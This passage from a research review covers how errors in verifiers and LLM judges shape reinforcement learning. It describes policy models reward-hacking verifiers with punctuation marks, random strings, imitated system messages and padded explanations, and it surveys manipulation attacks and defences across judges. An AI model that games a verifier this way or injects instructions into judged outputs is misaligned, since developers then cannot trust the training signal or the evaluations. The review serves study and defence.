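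To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then randomly flipped the rewards at fixed rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of 594 held-out problems on the first try. The table shows averages over five runs.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
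| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The results change direction at J = 0, as predicted. A verifier that rejected 70 percent of right answers was still useful, and at the same J, false negatives did less harm than false positives. The equation suggests that this is because a verifier that accepts few answers produces rewards with a smaller standard deviation, so each acceptance has more effect on training. On a problem that the model solves 12.8 percent of the time, learning should start about 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives.

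Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. Their runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the models with noisy rewards were still behind, so their claim about where the models end up is still a prediction.

### Systematic errors can stall training or ruin it

The errors of real verifiers usually depend on content. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied their effect by building known errors into a perfect verifier. They trained two models for 500 steps on sums of three to six decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly. The models initially solved 16 to 21 percent of the sums. The table shows how many they solved on the first try after training.

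| Error built into the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
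| Accepts any answer that names a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid the format that the verifier rejected. Systematic false positives were much worse. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100 percent by about step 50. After that, nearly every answer in a group earned the same reward, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped.

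The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned a different habit with each. They added the polite word at the start and still mostly worked through the sum correctly. With the programming language, they wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from the oracle. It is positive if the trigger tends to appear in correct answers. They trained OLMo3 against 51 verifiers, each of which accepted every answer containing a particular three-word trigger phrase. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage died out during training and did no harm. For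 example, two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. The first appeared in 12.8 percent of the model's initial answers, and the final oracle reward was 0.02. The second appeared in 5.9 percent, and the final reward was 0.89.

Neither J nor F1 would have predicted that collapse. The verifier that accepted the more common phrase started with a false positive rate of roughly 13 to 15 percent, so its J was about 0.86. The verifier that randomly accepted half of all wrong answers had a J of 0.5. On OLMo3's first answers, their F1 scores would have been about 0.73 and 0.44. Yet the model lost its ability to do the task when trained against the first verifier and reached 87.4 percent when trained against the second.

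Recalculating J during training wouldn't have helped. A verifier whose only errors are false positives has a true positive rate of 1, so its J can't fall below zero, and by the equation above the model should never get worse. But the equation assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. In a fuller version, Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of answer earn the same reward, the kind that was most common at the start crowds out the others. A wrong answer that the verifier always accepts earns the same reward as a right one, so it can crowd out right answers if it starts out common enough. That would explain why the frequency of the phrase mattered so much.

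J can also underestimate how well training will go. One verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything and its J was close to zero. Training started slowly but recovered as Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo3 learned to write English that the language detector failed to recognise.

A lower error rate didn't guarantee a better result, even when the errors were of the same kind. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to a worse outcome. This is probably because the one-sided errors taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

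The same flaw in a verifier can also ruin one model's training and leave another's unaffected. An instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters never mentioned the programming language, so it never triggered the error, and its training went normally. No one could have predicted both outcomes by testing the verifier alone.

These errors were planted in a simple task, while real verifiers have many flaws at once. But the pattern seems reliable, since it held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

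### A fine-tuned verifier that the model learned to fool

Huang and colleagues found the same problem with a real verifier for maths answers. They started with programs that use fixed rules to compare an answer with a reference answer. An answer these programs accept is almost certainly right, but they also reject many right answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° instead of π/4. The researchers therefore had a language model recheck every rejected answer.

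The second opinion first came from an ordinary reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, which worked well. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.3 percent on six maths benchmarks when trained with the rules and the second opinion, compared with 55.0 percent when trained with the rules alone.

The researchers then fine-tuned the small model on about 20,000 judgements that matched GPT-4o's. On answers that the rules had rejected, its average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, which corresponds to a rise in F1 from about 0.57 to 0.67. But after about 450 iterations of training with this verifier, the training reward rose sharply, while the oracle reward, based on GPT-4o's verdicts, later fell steeply. The best version of the model trained in that run averaged only 55.6 percent on the benchmarks, and later versions were much worse.

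In most of the exploits, the model answered with either a single punctuation mark or a long string of random characters. In one case, the answer was just an opening bracket. In its written reasoning, the verifier mistook the bracket for a set containing the correct number, then gave a sensible argument that such a set is equivalent to the number.

The reward came from the rules and the small model together. On the dataset used for training, this combined system had a precision of 0.983 and a recall of 0.973 with the fine-tuned model, compared with 0.986 and 0.968 with the original. Both versions had an F1 of about 0.98 but only one led to collapse, so a high F1 on clean data does not guarantee that a verifier will resist exploitation in training.

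The failure also occurred on two other datasets. On a second set of maths problems, the rewards diverged at about step 400, and the trained model averaged 55.5 percent on the benchmarks, compared with 58.7 percent with the rules alone. On general science questions, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and the trained model scored 35.9 percent on a graduate-level science test, slightly below the 36.4 percent it had scored before training.

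Fine-tuning alone may not have caused the new weakness. The fine-tuned verifier also received the original question, while the untrained one received only the two answers to compare. This change of prompt could have contributed to both the gain in accuracy and the weakness.

### Verifiers that return only a verdict

To find out how common such weaknesses are, Huang and colleagues paired each of 471 problems with 13 kinds of worthless answer. These included punctuation marks, random characters, bare assertions that the answer was correct, and text that imitated instructions to the verifier. None of these answers is right, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table compares five verifiers. Precision and recall again refer to answers that the rules had rejected, and F1 is calculated from average precision and average recall.

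| Verifier | Output | Precision | Recall | F1 | Worthless answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5B model | Reasoning, then verdict | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 12.3% |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B model | Reasoning, then verdict | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 18.8% |
| general-verifier | Reasoning, then verdict | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 7.7% |
| xVerify-0.5B | Verdict only | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| xVerify-3B | Verdict only | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.4% |

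The fine-tuned model and xVerify-0.5B have nearly the same F1, but the fine-tuned model accepted almost a fifth of the worthless answers, while xVerify-0.5B accepted almost none. The most accurate verifier in the table, general-verifier, accepted far more of them than either version of xVerify. Still, across all ten verifiers with both figures, the more accurate ones tended to accept somewhat fewer worthless answers.

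Generative verifiers write out their reasoning, while discriminative verifiers return only a verdict. Discriminative verifiers therefore have no reasoning for a misleading answer to steer. They are also trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones, which Huang and colleagues think teaches them to ignore everything else.

The advantage persisted during training. When the researchers used xVerify-3B as the second verifier, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward at every checkpoint they report, up to step 550. The trained model solved 21.7 percent of the problems from a 2024 maths competition, compared with 15.3 to 20.4 percent for models trained on the same data with other verifiers.

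That is good evidence for xVerify, but weaker for discriminative verifiers in general. Both discriminative verifiers in the study come from the xVerify family, so their training data could explain the result just as well as the form of their output. Some generative verifiers also did well. The largest general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted only 1.2 percent of the worthless answers, while a version of the same size specialised for maths accepted 12.0 percent. Despite general-verifier's weaknesses, models trained with it beat those trained with rules alone on all three datasets.

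The probes didn't predict exactly what would happen in training either. The original 1.5B verifier accepted 23.6 percent of the punctuation marks and 20.8 percent of the random strings, yet the model in training never exploited either weakness. Fine-tuning the verifier raised the first figure to 29.5 percent and cut the second to 10.6 percent, and the model in training exploited both weaknesses. Huang and colleagues suggest that their models weren't capable enough to find the original verifier's weaknesses. But the same model, trained on the same problems, found both tricks when it was trained with the fine-tuned verifier. Chance may have played a part, since a model can exploit a weakness only after it happens to find it.

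### Predicting the kind of failure before training

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) tests whether other measurements of a verifier can predict what training will do. The task was to explain the decisions of access policies, which are sets of rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each decision depends on up to ten facts, such as the agent's role and the tool it wants to use. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which facts settled any decision and therefore how good any explanation is.

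The true reward in this study is the F1 score of the explanations, not of the verifier. Precision is the share of cited facts that mattered to the decision, and recall is how fully the explanation covers some minimal set of facts sufficient for that decision. The study doesn't report an F1 for the verifiers, so it can't show directly whether a verifier's F1 predicts exploitation.

Instead, the researchers measured two other properties of each verifier before using it in training. The first is selection error, the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. The second is whether the verifier is optimistic, meaning its scores are too high on average, or pessimistic, meaning they are too low.

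They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters against each verifier for 150 steps. Its true reward was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two final rewards, each comes from a different random seed.

| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | Scores on average | True reward after training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward | 0 | Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | Improvement |
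| Citing enough facts, however many extra | 0.208 | Too high | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Recall without precision | 0.132 | Too high | 0.692 | Padding |
| Only the right decision | 0.504 | Too high | 0.714 | Learning stops |
| The true reward, with 15% of facts misread at random | 0.143 | Too low | 0.678, 0.648 | Diluted signal |
| A language model's reading of the explanation | 0.090 | Too low | 0.865 | No harm |

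Padding is the clearest case of exploitation. A verifier that ignores irrelevant facts gives full marks to an explanation that cites nearly everything, and the models learned to cite seven or eight facts where three would have been enough. The verifier that checked only the decision failed for a different reason: almost every answer already had the right decision. The answers therefore earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

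In a single run, training with the language-model judge went about as well as training with the exact reward. The researchers had informally expected the model to exploit the judge, whose scores during training looked too generous. But their audit had found that the judge mostly ranked explanations in the right order, with scores slightly too low on average. GRPO compares answers within a group, so ranking them correctly matters more than scoring them accurately.

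The researchers could predict which of the four effects a verifier would have from its selection error, the direction of its average error, and how often all the rewards in a group were the same in a short trial run, but they couldn't predict how large the effect would be. The first set of runs suggested a simple formula, in which optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same amount of misranking that reached the model. When the experiment was repeated with different software and other models, optimistic verifiers again did more damage in proportion, but the size of the damage changed. Rewarding sufficient facts without penalising extra ones lowered true reward by about 0.22 in the original runs and by between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten new runs.

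The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, such as the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision, and none accounted for it. But they found that a more capable starting model was more likely to exploit the verifier. The loss from padding was a negligible 0.017 with a weak version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and 0.087 with a better-prepared version. A verifier that resists exploitation when used to train a weak model may therefore fail with a stronger one.

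The study also shows that F1 can be a misleading measure of explanations. When the researchers tried the trained models on real access policies, the model that had learned to pad had the highest F1, 0.779, because it cited nearly every fact. Its recall of 0.965 more than made up for its low precision of 0.702.

### Where greater accuracy did help

Two studies support the view that a more accurate verifier is better to train against. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on 2,000 human-labelled answers, half of them correct, then used five of the verifiers to train the same 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems. The two most accurate, at 94.8 and 92.0 percent, produced large gains on three maths benchmarks. The other three, at 61 to 81 percent, produced smaller gains, and some runs made the model worse.

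These results measure the trained model's quality, but don't show whether it exploited the verifier. They also don't quite fit the theory of random errors. On a balanced test set, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so even the weakest of the five verifiers had a J of about 0.22. If its errors had been random and as common on the training problems as on the test set, training against it should have helped. Instead, it may have done harm, which suggests that some of the verifier's errors were systematic.

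The accuracy ranking also depends on the test. Yan and colleagues built a harder test from answers on which strong models disagreed. A rule-based program ranked fourth of the five on the main test but second on the harder one, ahead of one of the two verifiers that worked best in training. But the same verifier came first on both tests, so a developer who picked the top scorer would have chosen well using either.

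In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured exploitation directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. The verifier checked each answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as the reference panel.

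The stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on about 92 percent of rubric items in both subjects. The weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science. At regular checkpoints, the researchers calculated what share of the items the verifier had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weaker verifier, this exploitation rate rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger verifier, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend.

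Results on an independent medical benchmark showed the same pattern. The model trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger verifier was still improving at the end of training. The gap between the verifiers also seems to have widened during training. On the untrained model's answers, the weaker verifier's false positive rate was about two to four times that of the stronger one, but during training it gave about seven times as many wrong credits.

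This seems to conflict with what Huang and colleagues found, but the verifiers in the two studies differed in different ways. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In about a third of them, the verifier had accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. The mix of causes was nearly the same for both verifiers, so the stronger one had fewer weaknesses of the same kinds. In the study by Huang and colleagues, fine-tuning changed the kinds of weakness. It halved the acceptance of random strings but raised the acceptance of text that imitated system messages from 1.7 to 32.5 percent. An overall gain in accuracy can hide a new weakness like this, and one weakness is enough for a model to exploit the verifier.

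The accuracy gap was also much larger in the rubric study. The two verifiers were different models from the start, so something other than accuracy could explain part of the result. Each configuration had only one training run, although larger models trained against the weaker verifier showed the same rise in exploitation.

Even the stronger verifier didn't prevent a different kind of reward hacking. When three frontier models judged answers using the medical rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of questions. Without a rubric, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and very little to mistakes it should avoid. A more accurate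 verifier can't correct for that, because the model was earning its reward by meeting the rubrics' criteria.

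## Across many judges, do accuracy and robustness rise together?

In a mixed group of judges, the more accurate ones tend to be harder to manipulate. The best evidence is a comparison of 18 judges in which the ranking by accuracy was close to the ranking by robustness. But much of that agreement depends on including weak judges. Among judges that perform about equally well, the correlation is weaker. In some pairs with almost the same accuracy, a manipulation succeeds at least twice as often against one judge as against the other.

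Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* judges without ties it equals

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a judge's two ranks. Below, a positive value means that more accurate judges were more robust. Unless the text credits a coefficient to a study, it comes from a new calculation on that study's published figures.

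### Eighteen judges and twelve misleading cues

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 judges that write their verdicts and seven reward models that only return a score. Each test item was a pair of answers that people had already ranked. To each pair, the study added one of 12 cues that should not affect the verdict, such as extra length, a citation, a confident tone, or a claim that most people prefer the worse answer. For seven of the cues, a language model rewrote both answers so that the worse one had the cue and the better one lacked it. The study tested the reward models on only nine cues, because the other three apply only to a judge that sees both answers together.

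The table shows eight of the 18 judges.

| Judge | Clean accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 83.1% | 23.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 83.0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% |
| Prometheus-7B | 66.1% | 42.4% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 53.4% | 31.6% |

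Across all 18 judges, the rank correlation between accuracy and robustness is +0.85. It is +0.83 if we use only the nine tests run on every judge. For the 11 judges that write their verdicts, it is +0.93, but for the seven reward models it is +0.36, which could easily be due to chance.

The range of accuracy explains part of that contrast. The written-verdict judges range from 53 to 84 percent accuracy, while the reward models all lie between 79 and 83 percent. If we keep only the 11 judges of either kind with at least 79 percent accuracy, the correlation falls from +0.85 to +0.63, barely above what chance would produce one time in 20. This weaker correlation is the relevant one for a developer choosing from a shortlist of good judges.

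### Lucky verdicts and a test that rewarded a bias

Weak judges would have higher flip rates even if the cues had no effect. Suppose a judge recognises the better answer in some pairs and guesses in the rest. If its accuracy is *a*, it must be guessing on 2(1 − *a*) of the pairs and getting half of those right by luck. Lucky verdicts then make up (1 − *a*)/*a* of its correct ones. If any change to the text makes the judge guess again, half of the lucky verdicts flip, which gives a flip rate of

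(1 − *a*) / 2*a*.

That is about 10 percent for a judge with 84 percent accuracy and 26 percent for one with 66 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's actual flip rate was close to 10 percent, so its flips may be mostly noise. Prometheus's flip rate was 42 percent, well above 26 percent, so the cues must have misled it.

We can remove most of this noise by subtracting the verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Claude lost 384 correct verdicts and gained 291, a net loss of 2 percent of all pairs. Prometheus lost 1,251 and gained 352, a net loss of 20 percent. When we rank the 11 written-verdict judges by net loss, the correlation between accuracy and robustness is still +0.84, so luck can't be the whole explanation.

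The selection of test items could also have favoured strong general-purpose models. For nine of the cues, the researchers kept a pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better answer after the change. This removed pairs that had fooled Gemini, and perhaps pairs that would have fooled similar models. But the researchers didn't filter the test in which the judge was told that most people preferred the worse answer, and the correlation there was +0.89.

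Accuracy and robustness are almost uncorrelated on the test of answer order, with a rank correlation of −0.12. In the original pairs, the better answer always came first, and the manipulation was to put it second. A judge that simply favours the first answer therefore does very well on the original pairs. Qwen3-8B had the highest clean accuracy of the 11 judges, 86.4 percent, but lost 45.8 percent of its correct verdicts when the order changed. Claude had only 79.6 percent clean accuracy but lost 9.6 percent. The correlation is +0.05 on another test that put the better answer first, with a phrase between the answers suggesting second thoughts. So the correlation between accuracy and robustness depends on the clean test set as well as the judges, because a biased judge looks accurate if its bias matches the correct answers in that set.

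### What smaller groups show

Three studies from earlier sections also give both figures for each judge. The table lists their correlations beside those for the 18 judges. The last column shows how strong a correlation, positive or negative, must be for chance to produce one at least that strong less than 5 percent of the time.

| Study | Judges | Test of robustness | Correlation | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
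| Zhou, Huang and colleagues | 18 | Misleading cues | +0.85 | 0.47 |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 | Worthless answers | +0.42 | 0.65 |
| Gao | 4 | Four short additions | +1.0 | none possible |
| Eiras and colleagues | 4 | Request for a safe verdict | +1.0 | none possible |
| Eiras and colleagues | 4 | Refusal after the output | −0.2 | none possible |
| Eiras and colleagues | 4 | Refusals before and after | −0.4 | none possible |

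Four judges can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings will match or exactly reverse each other one time in 12. No result from four judges can therefore be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The two perfect correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Gao's ranking includes two models that missed most harmful outputs, and the request for a safe verdict barely changed F1, so that comparison is between each judge's F1 and nearly the same F1.

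For Huang and colleagues, the correlation is between each verifier's F1, calculated as in the previous section, and how often it accepted six representative kinds of worthless answer. This correlation depends entirely on the two xVerify models, the only verifiers that return just a verdict. Without them, it is +0.05.

Among Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's 11 judges, described earlier, the link leaned weakly the other way.

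*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports the strongest published correlation. Across eight judges, accuracy had a Pearson correlation of −0.957 with the share of verdicts that changed when two answers swapped places, so more accurate judges tended to be less sensitive to order. But some correlation was inevitable, because a judge that changes its preference when the answers swap places is right in one order and wrong in the other. If it does this on a share *f* of pairs, its accuracy, averaged over both orders, can be at most 1 − *f*/2. The weakest judge flipped on 32 percent of pairs, so its accuracy could not exceed 84 percent.

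A manipulation that only adds text to an output has no such built-in connection with clean accuracy. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) found a similar difference among seven judges. The judges' resistance to changes in answer order closely tracked their general capability, and the measures in this group had correlations of 0.83 to 0.96 with each other. Resistance to changes in style had a correlation of no more than 0.57 with any other measure.

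### Judges with nearly the same accuracy

Pairs of judges with similar clean scores show how much robustness can vary when accuracy is nearly the same. The success rates below can be compared within a pair but not between pairs, because the studies used different manipulations.

| Judge | Clean score | Manipulation succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% accuracy | 11.4% |
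| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% accuracy | 23.3% |
| xVerify-0.5B | F1 0.69 | 0.1% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | F1 0.67 | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | F1 0.63 | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | F1 0.65 | 30.9% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.91 agreement | 0.1% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 agreement | 11.5% |

The first pair is the most useful for a developer because both judges are 8-billion-parameter reward models from the same Llama generation. Zhou, Huang and colleagues attribute the robustness of the Skywork V2 models to larger and better-filtered preference data. Results for the rest of their reward models support this. Eleven pairs have accuracies within one percentage point of each other. In five of those pairs, all of which include a Skywork V2 model, one judge's flip rate is at least 1.8 times the other's.

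R1-Distill-Verifier is the fine-tuned verifier that a model learned to fool in the previous section. Of the two Qwen models, one is general and the other is specialised for maths. The same contrast appears at 1.5 billion parameters, where the general model has an F1 of 0.59 and accepted 6.9 percent of the worthless answers, while the maths model has an F1 of 0.60 and accepted 32.9 percent. Specialising in maths seems to have made these models much easier to fool without improving their F1.

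The last pair comes from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested verifiers on answers with no content, such as punctuation or a stock phrase that opens a solution. Both reward models were built on the same 7-billion-parameter model and agreed equally well with GPT-4o on ordinary answers, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The success rates are for blank answers to one set of general reasoning questions. The models differ mainly in that Master-RM's training data included empty openings labelled as wrong.

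These are selected pairs, and other judges with similar accuracy, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, also have similar flip rates. The pairs show that we can't treat equal accuracy as evidence of equal robustness, but we can't use them to estimate how often equally accurate judges differ in robustness.

### RobustJudge

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests the widest range of attacks. Its testing framework, RobustJudge, has 15 attacks and eight defences, and the latest version covers 13 models. The test items come from eight tasks, including translation, summarisation, programming and maths. For each item, a small model wrote a deliberately poor answer, and people checked that it was poor. The attacker then tried to get the judge to rate that answer highly.

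Eight of the attacks are fixed changes that need no feedback from the judge, and seven search for an effective change. The most effective attack combined several fixed ones. On translation, it succeeded 94.6 percent of the time when the judge scored a single answer, and 51.1 percent when the judge compared the poor answer with a good one. Attacks that used a model's weights transferred badly to other judges. They were tested only with small search budgets, so this result does not show that such attacks are weak when they use the judge's own weights.

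The large difference between 94.6 and 51.1 percent partly reflects the definitions. When the judge gives marks out of ten, the researchers calculate

(*s*′ − *s*)/10 − (*q*′ − *q*),

where *s* and *s*′ are the marks before and after the attack, and *q* and *q*′ are separate scores, between 0 and 1, for the quality of the content. They call the average of this quantity the improved score difference rate, or iSDR, and count an attack as successful on any item where it is positive. Subtracting the change in quality prevents a real improvement from looking like manipulation. But suppose that the judge gives a poor translation 3 out of 10 both before and after an attack, and the added text lowers the quality score from 0.40 to 0.35. The result is +0.05, which counts as a success although the judge did not change its mark.

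When the judge compares two answers, an attack counts as successful if the judge fails to choose the good one, even if it would have chosen wrongly without the attack. Unlike a flip rate, this measure therefore combines ordinary inaccuracy with vulnerability to manipulation.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested ten judges with seven of the attacks. JudgeLM-13B, a model trained for judging, had the lowest average attack success rate, 62.3 percent, though the rates for individual attacks ranged from 26.7 to 95.8 percent. GPT-4o had the lowest average iSDR, but attacks on it succeeded 71.3 percent of the time. The choice of measure matters a lot for GPT-5, which had an attack success rate of 82.8 percent but an average iSDR of only 0.118, equivalent to a little over one mark out of ten. The published comparison does not give the judges' clean accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether the more accurate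 judges resisted the attacks better.

The judge's prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. When Llama-3.1-8B compared two translations using one widely used prompt, three attacks succeeded 1.1 percent of the time on average, the lowest rate of four judges. With another prompt, they succeeded 42.8 percent of the time, the second-highest rate. A correlation between accuracy and robustness calculated with one prompt could therefore change with another.

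No defence was best on every measure. Breaking the text into different word fragments before judging reduced the success rate of attacks on translation to 16.8 percent but preserved only 29.7 percent of the judge's normal usefulness. Asking another language model to detect manipulation left 27.3 percent of attacks successful and accepted 66.7 percent of harmless inputs. Three defences that only reinforced the prompt kept more than 92 percent of normal usefulness but didn't reduce successful attacks.

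The researchers also examined a commercial judge run by Alibaba Cloud. Fixed attacks barely changed its score for one flawed answer, and a search guided by the returned scores didn't raise it stably either. When they added long irrelevant text to the result of that search, the overall score varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10 depending on the text's length. The experiment used only one answer, so we don't know how common the problem is.

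### Does a larger model make a more robust judge?

Larger models are often both more accurate and harder to manipulate, so size could produce a correlation between the two even if neither causes the other. In the closest comparison in RobustJudge, the average attack success rate fell from 76.7 percent for JudgeLM-7B to 62.3 percent for JudgeLM-13B. Huang and colleagues saw a similar but uneven trend in general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. The average acceptance rate for the six kinds of worthless answer was 6.9 percent at 1.5 billion parameters, 4.9 at 7 billion, 3.4 at 14 billion, 4.2 at 32 billion and 0.5 at 72 billion.

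Zhao and colleagues found the opposite with two of the same models. On a set of questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 9.0 percent of empty answers on average, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted 51.4 percent. Llama 3's rate also rose with size, from 55.0 percent at 8 billion parameters to 66.2 percent at 70 billion.

Differences in the prompts may explain the contradiction. Zhao and colleagues included the question in the judge's prompt, and found that leaving it out made judges much less vulnerable. Huang and colleagues gave their general-purpose models only the two answers to compare. A large model that can see the question may solve it and then treat the empty answer as if it contained that solution, though neither study's main results test this. Either way, we cannot predict from model size alone whether a larger judge will be more or less robust.

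Price is also a poor guide to a judge's reliability. In preliminary experiments, *Judge Reliability Harness* found that small and medium-sized open models could match or beat expensive frontier judges on reliability.

### Judge type, reasoning and familiar test data

The type of judge can also create or hide a correlation. The two xVerify models did this in the figures from Huang and colleagues, and a single judge nearly did so in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026). Diffusion models revise a whole passage several times, while most language models write one word fragment after another. The study's three diffusion judges were among the four most robust, and on a scale from 0 to 1 they averaged 0.047 higher than the other judges. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least robust judge by a clear margin, and without it the difference fell to 0.008, with a 95 percent confidence interval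 that includes zero. The same Claude model was one of the hardest to manipulate in the earlier refusal experiment.

Studies disagree on whether reasoning makes a judge more robust. Zhou, Huang and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning reduces bias, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini had some of the lowest flip rates. But Kimi-K2-Instruct, which they do not list among the reasoning models, flipped on 12.4 percent of its correct verdicts, nearly the same rate as o4-mini. Li, Xu and colleagues found no consistent advantage for reasoning models or for stronger models in general. Attacks on gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, succeeded 92.1 percent of the time. One explanation is that reasoning helps a judge discount a cue such as length, but not an instruction hidden in the output it is judging.

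*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, makes a better-controlled comparison under a different kind of pressure. The researchers asked nine frontier models for a verdict and then disputed it for up to ten turns. Grok 4.1 kept its original verdict 81 percent of the time with reasoning on and 65 percent with it off. The two Gemini 3 models, also with reasoning on, kept theirs 79 and 80 percent of the time. The other five judges, all with reasoning off, kept theirs between 42 and 70 percent of the time.

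The same study shows that a judge can be stable in one respect and unstable in another, a difference that any single correlation between accuracy and robustness hides. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 2 percent of its verdicts under trivial changes, such as a repeated request or a random string in the prompt, the lowest rate of any judge. Under sustained argument it changed 44 percent, making it the fourth easiest to persuade. Where correct labels existed, most changes were for the worse, including 70 percent of those produced by another model that adapted its arguments. The study deliberately used difficult items, which raised most of the rates, and many judges in use never receive a reply to their verdicts.

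Overlap between training and test data is another problem, because it can raise a judge's clean score without improving its judgement. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on harmful and harmless user requests. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0 percent of requests from public benchmarks but only 33.8 percent of new ones. Young suspects that the model had seen the public requests in training, though the new requests may have been harder. The study also tested requests, not model outputs. Still, if only some judges have seen the clean test set, their accuracy ranking partly reflects familiarity with it, which would usually weaken the correlation between accuracy and robustness.

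### How many judges would settle the question?

To detect a true rank correlation of ρ with 80 percent probability, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study needs roughly

*n* = 3 + 1.06 × (2.8 / artanh ρ)²

judges. The inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh, puts correlations on a scale where their random error is about the same size everywhere. The 2.8 combines the significance level with the desired probability of detection, and the 1.06 allows for the use of ranks.

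| True correlation | Judges needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 90 |

With ten verifiers, the study by Huang and colleagues could reliably detect only a very strong correlation, so its +0.42 is compatible with a moderate correlation or none. Eighteen judges are enough to be confident that the link in that mixed group is real, but not to estimate its strength precisely. The formula also assumes that the judges are independent. Several of the 18 are built on closely related Llama models and probably share weaknesses, which would make the effective sample smaller than 18.

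Testing fifty judges is realistic, since *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) describes an earlier study by Han and colleagues that compared 54 judges with expert labels. Running the same manipulations on every judge in such a group would give a much better answer than any study so far, especially if the researchers compared judges of similar size and type. They could also follow *Poly-Guard* (2025), which attacked five guard models only on harmful examples that all five had originally caught. Every judge would then be attacked on the same items, whatever its clean accuracy.

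### What happened with image classifiers

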